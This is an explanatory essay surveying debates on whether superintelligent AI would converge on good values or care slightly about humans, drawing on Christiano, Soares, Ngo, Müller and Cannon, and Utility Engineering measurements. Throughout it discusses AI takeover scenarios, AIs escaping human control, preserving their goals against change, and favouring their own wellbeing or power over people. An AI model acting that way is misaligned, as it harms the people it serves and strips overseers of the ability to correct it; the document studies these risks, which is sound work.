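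The man's indifference to Tuesday's pain causes a practical problem, because he does care about the pain once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he might sell his painkillers for £1, and on Tuesday he might pay £50 to get them back. He could solve this by caring about Tuesday's pain in advance, or by not caring about it even on Tuesday. Both attitudes are consistent, and skill at planning doesn't determine which he should adopt. A paperclip maximiser that always wants paperclips doesn't have this problem.

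One critic compares the space of possible beliefs to a spider's web with many dense clusters, each a set of beliefs that fit together well. Reasoning leads a thinker towards a nearby cluster, but nothing shows which cluster is true. The reply is that reasoning can do more than make beliefs consistent, and that a person who at first sees nothing wrong with the man's attitude can come to see that it is irrational. Much of the dispute depends on whether reasoning can do this, and whether it would also do so in a mind very unlike a human one.

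Defenders also reply to Bostrom's point that a strong enough desire could override a motivating belief. They say developers can't write such a desire directly into an AI, because its values are whatever training produces. But training could produce a strong desire by accident. Defenders also point out that people have used reflection to overcome powerful instincts, such as disgust at harmless behaviour. People usually do this by relying on something else they care about, though, such as fairness. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have nothing similar to rely on.

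Even an agent that came to see pleasure as good might pursue only its own. Defenders cite Parfit's argument that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary, but one of them admits it isn't obvious that reason requires anyone to care about others. Some very intelligent people don't care about others. If reflection led each agent to value only its own pleasure, superintelligences could all agree about what is good and still give other minds no weight.

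### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which includes every kind of thinking that people can do. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the premises use the same sense, and Müller and Cannon think at least one premise would then be false.

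General intelligence includes the ability to think about ethics. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent at Go couldn't also realise that it should reflect on its goals. They give four possible answers: the AI can't reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones.

Häggström rules out two of these, because a superintelligence could think about anything people can, and a goal that an agent doesn't act on isn't really its goal. He is unsure how often an AI would reflect on its final goal and thinks this may depend on its design. But he expects it to revise that goal only rarely, because it would judge any replacement by the goal it already has.

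Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from having to accept it. A more intelligent agent can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to believe it. Similarly, if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, then killing everyone isn't bad in that sense, and a more intelligent AI is less likely to think it is. Müller and Cannon's conclusion therefore depends on "bad" having a meaning that doesn't vary with the agent's goal, which raises the question of moral realism again. Häggström thinks both premises of the case for AI risk need only instrumental intelligence. This seems right, since an AI could escape human control by being good at persuasion, engineering and planning, whether or not it was motivated by ethics.

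The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and see that preserving ecosystems was a better one. Häggström answered that an agent that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show which kind of agent training would produce. An AI with the more complicated goal is also possible, and what it considered worthier would determine where reflection led it.

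### How scattered values become simpler

Minds might also converge without any moral truth, if reflection tended to change values in a particular direction. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that reflection tends to make values simpler. He defines value systematisation as the process by which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarians, who begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about welfare and treat many other values as means to it.

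According to Ngo, agents balance simplicity against conservatism, which means keeping the values they already have. He gives no formula, but one could represent the balance as a cost,

L + λD,

where L is the length of a description of the new values, D measures how far they depart from the old ones, and λ is the weight the agent gives to conservatism. The numbers in the table are invented.

| New values | L | D | Cost if λ = 0.2 | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 3 |
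|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much pleasure as possible | 10 | 30 | 16 | 40 | 100 |
| Every being gets what it wants | 15 | 20 | 19 | 35 | 75 |
| The old values, unchanged | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the agent adopts the values with the lowest score, it chooses pleasure when λ is 0.2 and what others want when λ is 1, and it keeps its old values when λ is 3. So agents with the same starting values can end up with different ones. If λ were zero, the starting values would make no difference, and all agents with the same concepts would adopt the simplest value they could express. But the simplest possibility may be to want nothing at all, so the agents could all converge on not caring what happens.

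Ngo's own examples also suggest that reflection could lead to many different values. An AI that starts out valuing human morality and coordination with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards other agents. One that starts out valuing human morality and obedience might instead try to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. One that starts out valuing curiosity and stockpiling resources might end up wanting power over the world.

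Ngo doubts that AIs would simplify their values as far as something like paperclips. Whether a value is simple depends on the concepts an agent already uses, and even a superintelligence would need concepts at many scales. Power and intelligence might be fairly simple in terms of those concepts, and much closer to the agent's original values than paperclips are. He thinks human flourishing might not be much more complicated. Simplification could therefore lead agents toward several different sets of values, only some of which include concern for other minds.

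Training can also make values narrower. For example, an AI that values resources in general might come to want only money if it later trains in settings where money is the only resource. Ngo adds that once an agent has absorbed all but one of its values into a single principle, it may find the remaining value too complicated to keep. Concern for weaker minds could be part of that principle or the value the agent drops.

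A commenter on the essay asks why an agent would replace its values at all. If it cares about Alice and Bob, it might use "help people" as a shortcut when making large plans, but it would keep checking that the plans were good for Alice and Bob. Ngo replies that an agent's old values often don't settle questions such as what counts as lying, or what to do when two rules conflict. This is a good reason to make values more precise, but an agent could also do that by adding exceptions. Another commenter notes that experts often learn skills such as chess this way, using rules that become more detailed over time. Ngo observes that people rarely systematise their taste in food, and he expects that AIs may care less about simplicity than people do, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data.

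### Humans after long reflection

Humans have similar bodies and brains, so they should find it easier to agree with each other than with an AI. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, arrive at an accurate view of what is good and be strongly motivated to pursue it.

People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants people to feel pleasure and someone who wants them to get what they want can both support building hospitals. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for uniform bliss in which people have hardly any preferences, and the two would no longer agree. Social pressure also creates agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of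 it.

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place will still be close together after 10 metres, but not necessarily after 100 miles. If each takes n steps of one metre in random directions, they will typically be about √(2n) metres apart, which is 4.5 metres after ten steps and 1.4 kilometres after a million. But if they moved 1 per cent of the way back to a shared point before each step, they would typically stay about 10 metres apart however long they walked. Expecting convergence therefore requires a reason to think that something pulls reflecting minds together in this way.

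Moral truth might lead different minds to the same values, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it would seem strange to most people, who might not want to act on it. If there is no moral truth, they think reflection leaves too many choices open. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Before that, they would have had to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuitions and how far to depart from their present values.

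Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might not take their advice. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but they would probably still buy the present.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in a future where some people converge on the right values and trade with the rest. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. But these estimates concern a demanding standard, achieving most of the value that the future could have. Minds that disagree about the best possible future could still agree that other minds matter, just as the two utilitarians might disagree about the ideal experience and still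 agree that the pain of any existing creature is bad.

Carlsmith gives further reasons to doubt that humans would agree. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Moral theories likewise agree about familiar cases, such as stealing from the poor, because people designed them to fit those cases. But taken to extremes, one theory might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and another might have people sing God's praises for ever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even theories that are alike in most other ways can separate like this. Classical utilitarians would aim for a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians,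 who give priority to preventing suffering, might prefer an empty one.

Carlsmith also applies one of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI to humans. An agent can correct a false belief when its predictions fail. It has no similar way to correct its final goals, so if it tries to make them consistent, it could settle on many different sets. Human motives are inconsistent too, so reflection could lead different people to different sets. Many people also want things mainly for themselves or their families. If Bob wants comfort for himself and Sally wants it for herself, they could agree on every fact and still want different outcomes. These arguments mean that agreement needs an explanation, but they don't show that humans would diverge, since nobody has observed people reflecting for thousands of years.

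### Agreement with a common cause

If humans would agree after reflection, what we can infer about other minds depends on why they would agree. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that use the evolutionary origin of human values to cast doubt on them. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. The philosopher Sharon Street thinks evolution had a similar effect on values. She argues that natural selection favoured attitudes that helped human ancestors reproduce, and that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the attitudes matched the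 truths.

If a million people took a pill that gave them all the same belief about baobabs, their agreement would be no better evidence than one person's belief. Human agreement about fairness or cruelty may be similar, because all humans share an evolutionary history. Dale and Saad are mainly concerned with which values AIs should have and how to instill them, but the point also limits what we can infer about other minds from human agreement. A species that evolved differently would have had different influences on its values. Agreement with aliens would be much better evidence that reflection leads many kinds of mind to the same values, although aliens might also have evolved under pressure to cooperate.

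Some of these debunking arguments target only certain values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not universal benevolence. François Jaquet makes a similar argument against favouring one's own species. An agent that accepted only these arguments might come to care about more minds. But Dale and Saad warn that an AI could take such reasoning too far, for example by rejecting the importance of friends and family as well. Even an unsound argument could change its values in this way. An AI might apply the same reasoning to its own concern for people, on the grounds that training had produced it.

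AIs that learn from human writing inherit some effects of human evolution, so if they come to share human moral views, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from minds with a separate origin.

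## Whether a superintelligence would care a little about weaker minds

Even a very slight concern for people might be enough for a superintelligence to leave them alive, whether or not it discovered moral truth or agreed with them about the best possible future. In 2023 Christiano and Soares argued about how likely such a concern is, in the comments under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. The 2024 discussion thread *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly nice"?* reprinted most of the exchange and asked readers for better arguments.

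Soares would welcome a future full of alien minds enjoying themselves in ways he could hardly understand. But he argues that this generous wish is itself a human value, so an AI won't adopt it merely because it is generous. Christiano doesn't dispute that, but he objects to a further claim he attributes to Soares and Yudkowsky, that an unaligned AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

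### A trillionth of an AI's resources

Christiano used "kindness" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean giving some weight to what existing weak agents want. He measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping them get what they want. Soares thought the word suggested too much and renamed the idea pseudokindness. It corresponds to a small positive w that covers only existing minds.

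Christiano thinks humanity as a whole would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on what weak creatures want, although cows would get only a small part of that. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. That would mean they were confident that AIs will be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed. Soares replied that he wasn't sure he would go above 90 per cent. He also granted that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources in exactly the right way would give people now alive a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

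A trillionth of the Sun's output would be enough to power human bodies but far less than the light that reaches Earth. A billionth would be about twice that light. Similarly, Christiano thought that at a trillionth it mattered whether an AI might kill people but store their brain states to run later, while he didn't think anyone had to die at a billionth.

He also argued that a messier mind, one with more preferences, has more chances to be slightly kind. Similarly, in the toy model of goals drawn from human concepts, an AI with more values was more likely to care about weaker minds. The argument works only if the preferences are fairly independent, because adding more wouldn't help if they were all kind or all unkind together.

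Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thought that allowing a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill that many. An AI that cared slightly about people could still kill them in a struggle for control or by industrialising the planet too fast. It could also have stronger preferences about people that conflicted with their survival. Elsewhere in the comments, he wrote that considerations of trade and decision theory probably matter more than pseudokindness to whether people survive.

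### One observed case

Humans turned out slightly kind. How much this reveals about other minds depends on what one believed beforehand, and how firmly. One can express a prior opinion as a record of imaginary observations, a kind minds and b unkind ones, so that the next mind is kind with probability a/(a + b). One real observation of a kind mind changes the probability to

(a + 1)/(a + b + 1).

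| Prior opinion | a | b | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness could have any frequency | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Kind minds are rare, and this is fairly certain | 1 | 999 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Nearly all minds are kind or nearly none are, and probably none | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 50% |

The last two opinions start from the same figure, but a single case barely moves the middle row and moves the last to even odds. Someone who holds the middle opinion therefore needs a reason for being so sure that kindness is rare. Christiano complained that his opponents hadn't given one. He argued that competition puts hardly any pressure on weights this small, so their confidence had to come from guesses about which minds evolution and training tend to produce. He considered those guesses weaker evidence than even one observation.

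The calculation favors Christiano by treating an AI as another draw from the population that produced humans. AIs are produced by training rather than evolution, so a fact about evolution may not apply to them. Eight billion people also aren't eight billion independent observations, because they share ancestors.

A further worry is that humans chose the question because of their own traits, like the Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Any species might pick out one of its own oddities and expect to find it everywhere. Christiano agreed that this would be a mistake for art, since people ask whether AIs will like art only because people like it. But any species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, has reason to wonder whether the AI will kill it, so this question doesn't arise from a human oddity.

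This answers the worry about the question itself, but not a related worry about which species are able to ask it. If only kind species could cooperate well enough to build computers, every species that wondered about its AI would find that it was itself kind, however rare kindness was among minds in general. Its own kindness would then be no evidence that kindness is common. Nobody knows whether building computers requires kindness. Ants cooperate in enormous colonies with no apparent sympathy for outsiders, which suggests that it might not.

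Soares tried to restate the argument in numbers. In his version, humans came to care a little about what other creatures want, in some intuitively reasonable way, so one might start with a chance of about 50 per cent that another kind of mind would too. Peculiarities of human development might lower this to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent, especially for such weak preferences. He asked Christiano whether this was a reasonable paraphrase, but the exchange contains no answer. Christiano had already written that the differences between humans and AIs could lower the chance to about 50 per cent "or even somewhat lower", but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke". His statement is compatible with the paraphrase but doesn't commit him to a minimum of 10 per cent. He separately estimated a 50 per cent chance that a takeover kills billions.

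Moving from even odds to a 10 per cent chance that AIs have this concern requires evidence that is 9 times as likely if they lack it as if they have it. Moving to 0.1 per cent requires evidence that is 999 times as likely. Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a random unaligned AI would keep people and warp them in a direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000.

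### Accidents of human evolution

The main attempt to supply such evidence is the argument that human kindness depended on a series of accidents. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument at length. It suggests that people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe because early humans had to predict friends and rivals, and could use their own brains as models of other people's. On this account, they imagined another person's pain with the same machinery that feels pain, so imagining it hurt a little.

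AI developers train their systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers to improve its results. The network doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a template. It has no toes and feels no pain, so it has to learn about both from outside.

Other accidents shaped whom people care about. Friendship and family love evolved when human ancestors weren't clever enough to calculate whom they would benefit from helping, and those feelings broadened into general goodwill. Aliens that were better at mathematics might have evolved exact instincts about kinship, with one level of concern for a relative who shares half their genes and another for one who shares an eighth. A cultural accident, the belief that one God made everybody, helped to end slavery, and according to the book's website, people probably wouldn't have reached the same point without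 some such belief. According to the same page, it would be sad but not shocking if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders like us. That figure is an illustration, and the page puts the chance for AIs much lower.

Christiano had answered a similar list from Yudkowsky in 2023, which gave about ten factors behind human kindness, including the trading of favours, empathy and religion. Yudkowsky took the list to imply perhaps a 5 per cent chance of such kindness in aliens and roughly zero in AIs. Christiano thought the length of the list counted against that conclusion. If ten unrelated factors each made humans a little kinder, other species would probably have had some such factors of their own, and kindness that depends on many factors would vary less between species than kindness that depends on one.

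Whether he is right depends on how the factors combine. Suppose there are ten, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of arising in a given species. If any one of them is enough for slight kindness, 1,023 species in 1,024 will have it, but if all ten are needed, only one in 1,024 will. The website's account seems to include both accidents that could produce concern on their own and accidents that depend on others. Empathy and family feeling look like separate sources of concern, while a doctrine of universal brotherhood probably had to build on feelings that people already had. The need for several factors together matters more for a strong and universal concern than for the trillionth that Christiano was discussing.

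*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* explains empathy differently. People constantly simulate how others would react to them, even in a grocery store, and doing what others want often feels good in itself. If this motive comes from modelling people, an AI that models people well might acquire something like it. But a swindler can model his victims accurately without caring about them. The human evidence also comes from brains that simulate other brains of the same design, and an AI does not share that design.

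Christiano pointed out several influences that could make AIs kind: being kind to people works well during training, AIs learn to imitate humans, who are known for some kindness, and everyone expects AIs to appear kind. He could imagine AIs having the same argument in reverse and finding it absurd that evolved creatures might be kind. Yudkowsky expects such influences to produce odd substitutes for kindness, just as appetites that once served survival and reproduction now lead humans to eat ice cream and use condoms. Christiano replied that weaker influences had given humans a kindness that extends well beyond the people it evolved for, so he found it strange to be sure that stronger ones would fail to make AIs kind.

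Christiano found one argument for the opposite view compelling. Human motives evolved mostly while humans were still fairly stupid, and if evolution had kept shaping them as humans grew more intelligent, it might eventually have removed kindness. Developers do keep training AIs as they become more capable. This training would remove kindness only if kindness lowered an AI's score, but Christiano agreed that long training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would remove it.

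### Caring in the right way

Soares also denied that humans are pseudokind, which, if correct, would leave Christiano without his only example. He wrote that he might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become wiser creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would also rather teach it about friendship than fulfil its desires. On this view, human concern for other minds includes a wish to improve them, and an AI's concern would include a wish to make changes that it considered improvements.

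An AI that tried to satisfy people's preferences would still have to decide which ones. If it granted people's wishes, only the most careful people would survive. If it took a baby's preferences as they are, it isn't clear whether the baby should ever grow up. Soares thinks a good outcome requires something close to extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Many kinds of concern fall short of this. He gives the example of teenagers with foolish philosophies who might commit themselves to those philosophies forever if they had the power.

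Christiano thought this made ordinary decency sound far too difficult. A person who tries to help some creatures and finds that they hate the help will usually try something else. He imagined members of a weaker species talking before humans arrive. One hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, and another is sure the humans will remake their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano found the first far more reasonable, because trying to respect what others want usually involves respecting their autonomy. He made an exception for some utilitarians, who might "help" people in ways most people would consider as bad as death.

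Soares answered that the creatures might never object, because they could approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, suggested a much simpler form of care as a first approximation, which is to give the weaker minds some resources and not interfere. Interference would then need a justification, and the AI wouldn't have to work out anybody's ideal future. People could still ruin themselves, as they could without an AI.

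The 2025 version of Soares's objection is in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the same website as the account of human contingency. It distinguishes an AI that has all of human values at a low weight from an AI that has only some of them. In the formula for the milder agent, the second AI maximises

(1 − w) · P + w · S′,

where S′ resembles S, what other minds want, but isn't the same. Raising w doesn't help if S′ is wrong, and may do harm.

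The page describes several versions of S′ that fit the phrase "free people getting what they want". An AI might grant any wish within a small budget, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals almost equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. Or it might put copies of human brains in a simulation and leave them alone, so that the first to master the system became permanent dictators. The AI's other preferences could also distort its concern. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI fond of people might likewise want to change some things about them.

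According to the page, these are illustrations rather than forecasts, and a list of bad possibilities doesn't show that they are likelier than good ones. Some of them would leave people alive, at least for a while. The website is about whether people would have a wonderful future, while Christiano asks whether the AI would kill them. An AI that cared about people in a clumsy way could let them live without giving them a wonderful future. Soares has moved from expecting death towards expecting some chance of a warped survival, which would fall between death and a wonderful future.

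### Existing minds and better ones

Oliver Habryka, another participant in the 2023 exchange, granted that an AI of roughly human ability might care about existing minds, though he thought it unlikely. He doubted that this concern would last once the AI became superintelligent, because it would rethink its basic concepts, gain the power to create any mind it liked, and might come to prefer minds it thought more deserving of its kindness. He speculated that a language model's ideal human might be a process much better than any person at producing internet text. He expected that, after long reflection, he himself would probably give no special consideration to beings just because they were alive in 2022.

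Christiano replied that this was a prediction about people. He didn't believe that humans would drop 99 per cent of their kindness towards existing creatures if they had time to think. He described the view as utilitarian, since few people other than utilitarians treat existing and merely possible creatures alike. Ryan Greenblatt, also in the discussion, thought Habryka's view implied that humans would choose human extinction on reflection, which he found implausible. Greenblatt might accept the deletion of spare copies of himself to free resources for something better, but only because he would consent to it. He would expect to keep alive anyone who objected to dying.

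Habryka answered with an analogy. Someone from an earlier age might find it harsh that modern people do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. But modern people have stopped thinking in those terms, rather than become cruel. A superintelligence might similarly stop thinking in terms of "existing", "weak" or "preferences".

The analogy is weaker than it appears, because people stopped making offerings to the gods when they concluded that the gods didn't exist. An AI that revised its idea of a preference would still be dealing with people who objected to dying. It could decide that their objections didn't count, but that would change what it cared about as well as how it described the world. Habryka's claim that ideas of kindness could develop in thousands of different directions is more convincing, since people who think hard about ethics already reach conclusions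 that horrify one another.

A participant in the 2023 comments suggested that an AI with any kindness would avoid ways of reflecting that led to horrifying results. Habryka agreed that the AI wouldn't be horrified by the result, but he expected that he would be, because the AI would start from different assumptions about how to reflect.

One respondent to the 2024 thread described how this could happen without any loss of affection. A woman might love her country's culture as a whole, but if she could rewrite every detail, she would keep what she liked and change so much else that her neighbours wouldn't recognise it. People with unlimited power might also redesign dogs to be tidier and more obedient. Hardly anyone wants to remake their friends in a more pleasing form. The respondent thinks this restraint comes from long cultural refinement, in which people could push back against those who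 cared for them badly. No known training method gives people as much influence over an AI's values. The respondent therefore expects AIs to care about humanity the way people care about a culture or a breed of dog.

### Stronger desires

A small concern determines what an agent does only if nothing stronger opposes it. Humans, for example, spend some money on animal welfare and far more on meat, milk and eggs. One respondent in 2024 concluded that an AI devoting a millionth of its concern to people would mean little unless its other goals led it to leave them alone.

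Christiano had already written that people kill cows as a means to something else, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. On this account, farm animals are in danger because people want something that only the animals' bodies provide. People would be in similar danger if an AI wanted something from them that it couldn't get more easily elsewhere, but human bodies aren't especially useful for most goals. The comparison is worse for people when the resource is land or energy, which almost any ambitious agent can use. Another respondent asked how many of your children would have to face starvation before you would kill a dog for food, and noted that an AI could treat all available energy as food for its descendants. One reply was that people with plenty to eat often pay for nature reserves. But an AI that wanted more as it gained more might never feel that it had plenty.

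Christiano set cruel desires aside at the start, since he was arguing only against the idea that AIs will be indifferent. The commenter thought a slight pleasure in enemies' suffering was just as possible. Christiano agreed that an AI might well want things for people that they don't want for themselves, but he thought training gives AIs much less reason to become spiteful than evolution gave humans, because spite would rarely improve an AI's results. The commenter suggested that spite could come from training AIs to compete with each other, or from a clumsy attempt to teach them justice.

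Human kindness also varies enormously. Another 2024 respondent contrasted St Francis, who preached to animals, with Spinoza, who in the respondent's account thought animals' apparent suffering can't matter. The respondent also pointed out that millions of ordinary people followed Gandhi and millions followed Hitler. Humanity could give outsiders more than a millionth on average even if many people gave them nothing, so an AI that resembled one particular human might have no pseudokindness.

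### Minds that learn from human writing

Several respondents to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly nice"?* thought the 2023 exchange was too broad because it was about minds in general, while the first superintelligences will probably be descended from language models, or at least learn a great deal from human language. Humans wrote the material such systems learn from, so the human case is better evidence about them than a single sample from all possible minds would be. An argument that they would be slightly kind therefore doesn't have to show that aliens would be kind too.

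One respondent considered how each stage of training might affect a model's kindness. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, imitates human behaviour, with kindness varying about as much as it does in books and on the internet. Further training on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness seems to make it kinder. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for reaching some goal, could teach it to seek power and make it less kind. The respondent guessed that kindness would by default be somewhere near the human level. A decade earlier, people at MIRI and on the forum that hosted the exchange had mostly expected developers to rely on reinforcement learning from the start, and so expected almost no kindness.

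Others doubted that the resemblance goes deep enough. People who behave kindly usually have a kind motive, but a model could produce kind words without any preference for kindness. One respondent thought that current models don't yet have preferences in the relevant sense. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* notes that an AI that picked up values from whatever it read would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless it had some bias towards the ideas that people speak of fondly. Training on human ratings is an attempt to create such a bias, though raters can reward only the behavior they see.

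Much of the disagreement in the 2024 answers came from different views of how training fails. If an AI ends up with a distorted version of what its developers wanted, it may retain some concern for people. If it learns to satisfy its developers while its real goal is something unrelated, its good behaviour shows little more than that it understands what they want. Respondents who expected the first kind of failure were generally more hopeful about slight kindness. One of them later became less hopeful, arguing that AIs would be under pressure to save computing power and that taking people into account would complicate every plan.

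Another respondent thought the outcome would depend on what happens once such a mind can revise its own goals. People have many conflicting values and die before these settle into a stable arrangement. An AI might reach a stable arrangement quickly, and nobody knows whether it would keep the kindness it learned from people. The respondent expected developers to build AIs that follow instructions before any that act on their own values, which would give people some chance to correct an AI's goals before it became independent.

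## What the values of today's language models show

Nobody can examine a superintelligence yet, but several groups have tried to measure what language models prefer. These measurements can show which values current methods of building AI tend to produce, which is one of the things writers mean by an attractor. They can't show what a far more capable system would want after revising its own goals, or which goals would survive a long competition. Most of them also record answers to questions, and a system that gives kind answers may not act kindly when it would gain by being unkind.

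Agreement among language models is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text, use similar methods to turn them into assistants, and sometimes train one model on another's output. Like the people who all took the same pill about baobab trees, the models may agree only because of what went into them. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If shared training gives the answers of every pair of n models a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as the average of

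n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 106 models and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), that is about two.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a utility function could describe a language model's choices. They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, using 500 short descriptions of events that ranged from receiving a coffee mug to the discovery of a new particle. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

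Models don't always repeat their answers, so the researchers gave each event a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. If event x has a mean utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the predicted chance that a model picks x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the mean for x is one point higher than the mean for y and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers adjusted the means and variances until the predictions matched the answers as closely as possible, then tried to predict choices they had left out.

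The fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of the remaining choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Utilities fitted to a program that answered at random predicted 50.3 per cent of its remaining choices. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used to measure capability (correlation about 0.76). More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. They also came closer to valuing each gamble at the average value of its possible results.

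All this is evidence that the models' preferences are consistent, but a consistent agent can have any goal, such as making paperclips. More capable models also had more similar utilities, even when different companies had built them, and this result bears more directly on whether values cluster. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suspect that it comes from overlapping training data.

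If they are right, the convergence may have little to do with intelligence. Two students who each read ten random books from a library of 1,000 will probably have no book in common. If each reads 900, they will share at least 800, and their opinions will probably be more alike, even though neither has discovered a truth that the books don't contain. Similarly, larger models have generally been trained on more of the same text. To tell whether intelligence or shared text explains the convergence, someone would have to train equally capable models on very different texts.

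A second experiment suggests that the shared values aren't firmly fixed. The researchers simulated an assembly of US citizens and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose as the assembly would. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political preferences moved away from the tight group formed by most other models. The experiment didn't test whether the model would later return to the shared values, as one would expect if they were an attractor.

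### Trading human welfare against AI welfare

The same method gives a rough indication of how much weight a model puts on different minds. Mazeika and colleagues asked about varying amounts of a good, such as years of healthy life for a particular person, and fitted the utility of N units of good X with the curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b.

They could then calculate how many units of one good a model would exchange for another. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It valued another AI's wellbeing less than the American's but more than that of some well-known public figures. It would also trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model may deny ranking lives this way if asked directly.

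These exchange rates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If two goods have the same a, a model is indifferent between N units of the first and M units of the second when

N / M = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a).

Suppose the gap between b₂ and b₁ is 1. If a is 0.5, one unit of the second good is worth about seven of the first. If a is 0.1, it is worth about 22,000. When a is small, the model's answers hardly depend on whether a question mentions ten people or a thousand, so the formula can make a mild preference seem like extreme contempt for some people. The order of the goods is therefore more reliable than the ratios between them.

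GPT-4o's answers suggest that a language model can give weight to other minds and divide that weight among them in ways its makers didn't intend. They don't show what the model would give up for its own wellbeing, because it loses nothing by choosing A or B. It is also unclear what "GPT-4o's wellbeing" means in such a question. A model might choose its own wellbeing because it has learned how a person would answer about themselves.

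Some of the other results resemble the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. As capability rose, the models' utilities became slightly more favourable to outcomes in which AIs like themselves spread or an AI gained power without coercion. They became less favourable to coercive power. More capable models also valued futures less if their strongest current preferences had reversed. That fits the prediction that agents will try to preserve their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

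### Ladders of graded statements

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that a good fit to a fixed list of choices proves much. If a model prefers a decent electricity generator to a new bicycle, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the same bicycle. To test this, they built "ladders" of seven statements in which one feature improves with each step up. They used another language model to write the variations, starting from statements in *Utility Engineering*. After checks by people and a third model, they kept 100 of 146 ladders.

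They then compared every statement on each ladder with 30 fixed statements from outside it, 20 times each. Write p₁ for the share of trials in which a model chooses the lowest rung over a given outside statement, and p₇ for the highest. A sequence passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

A model that chose the seven rungs 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 per cent of the time would fail because of the small drop from 50 to 48 per cent at the fifth rung.

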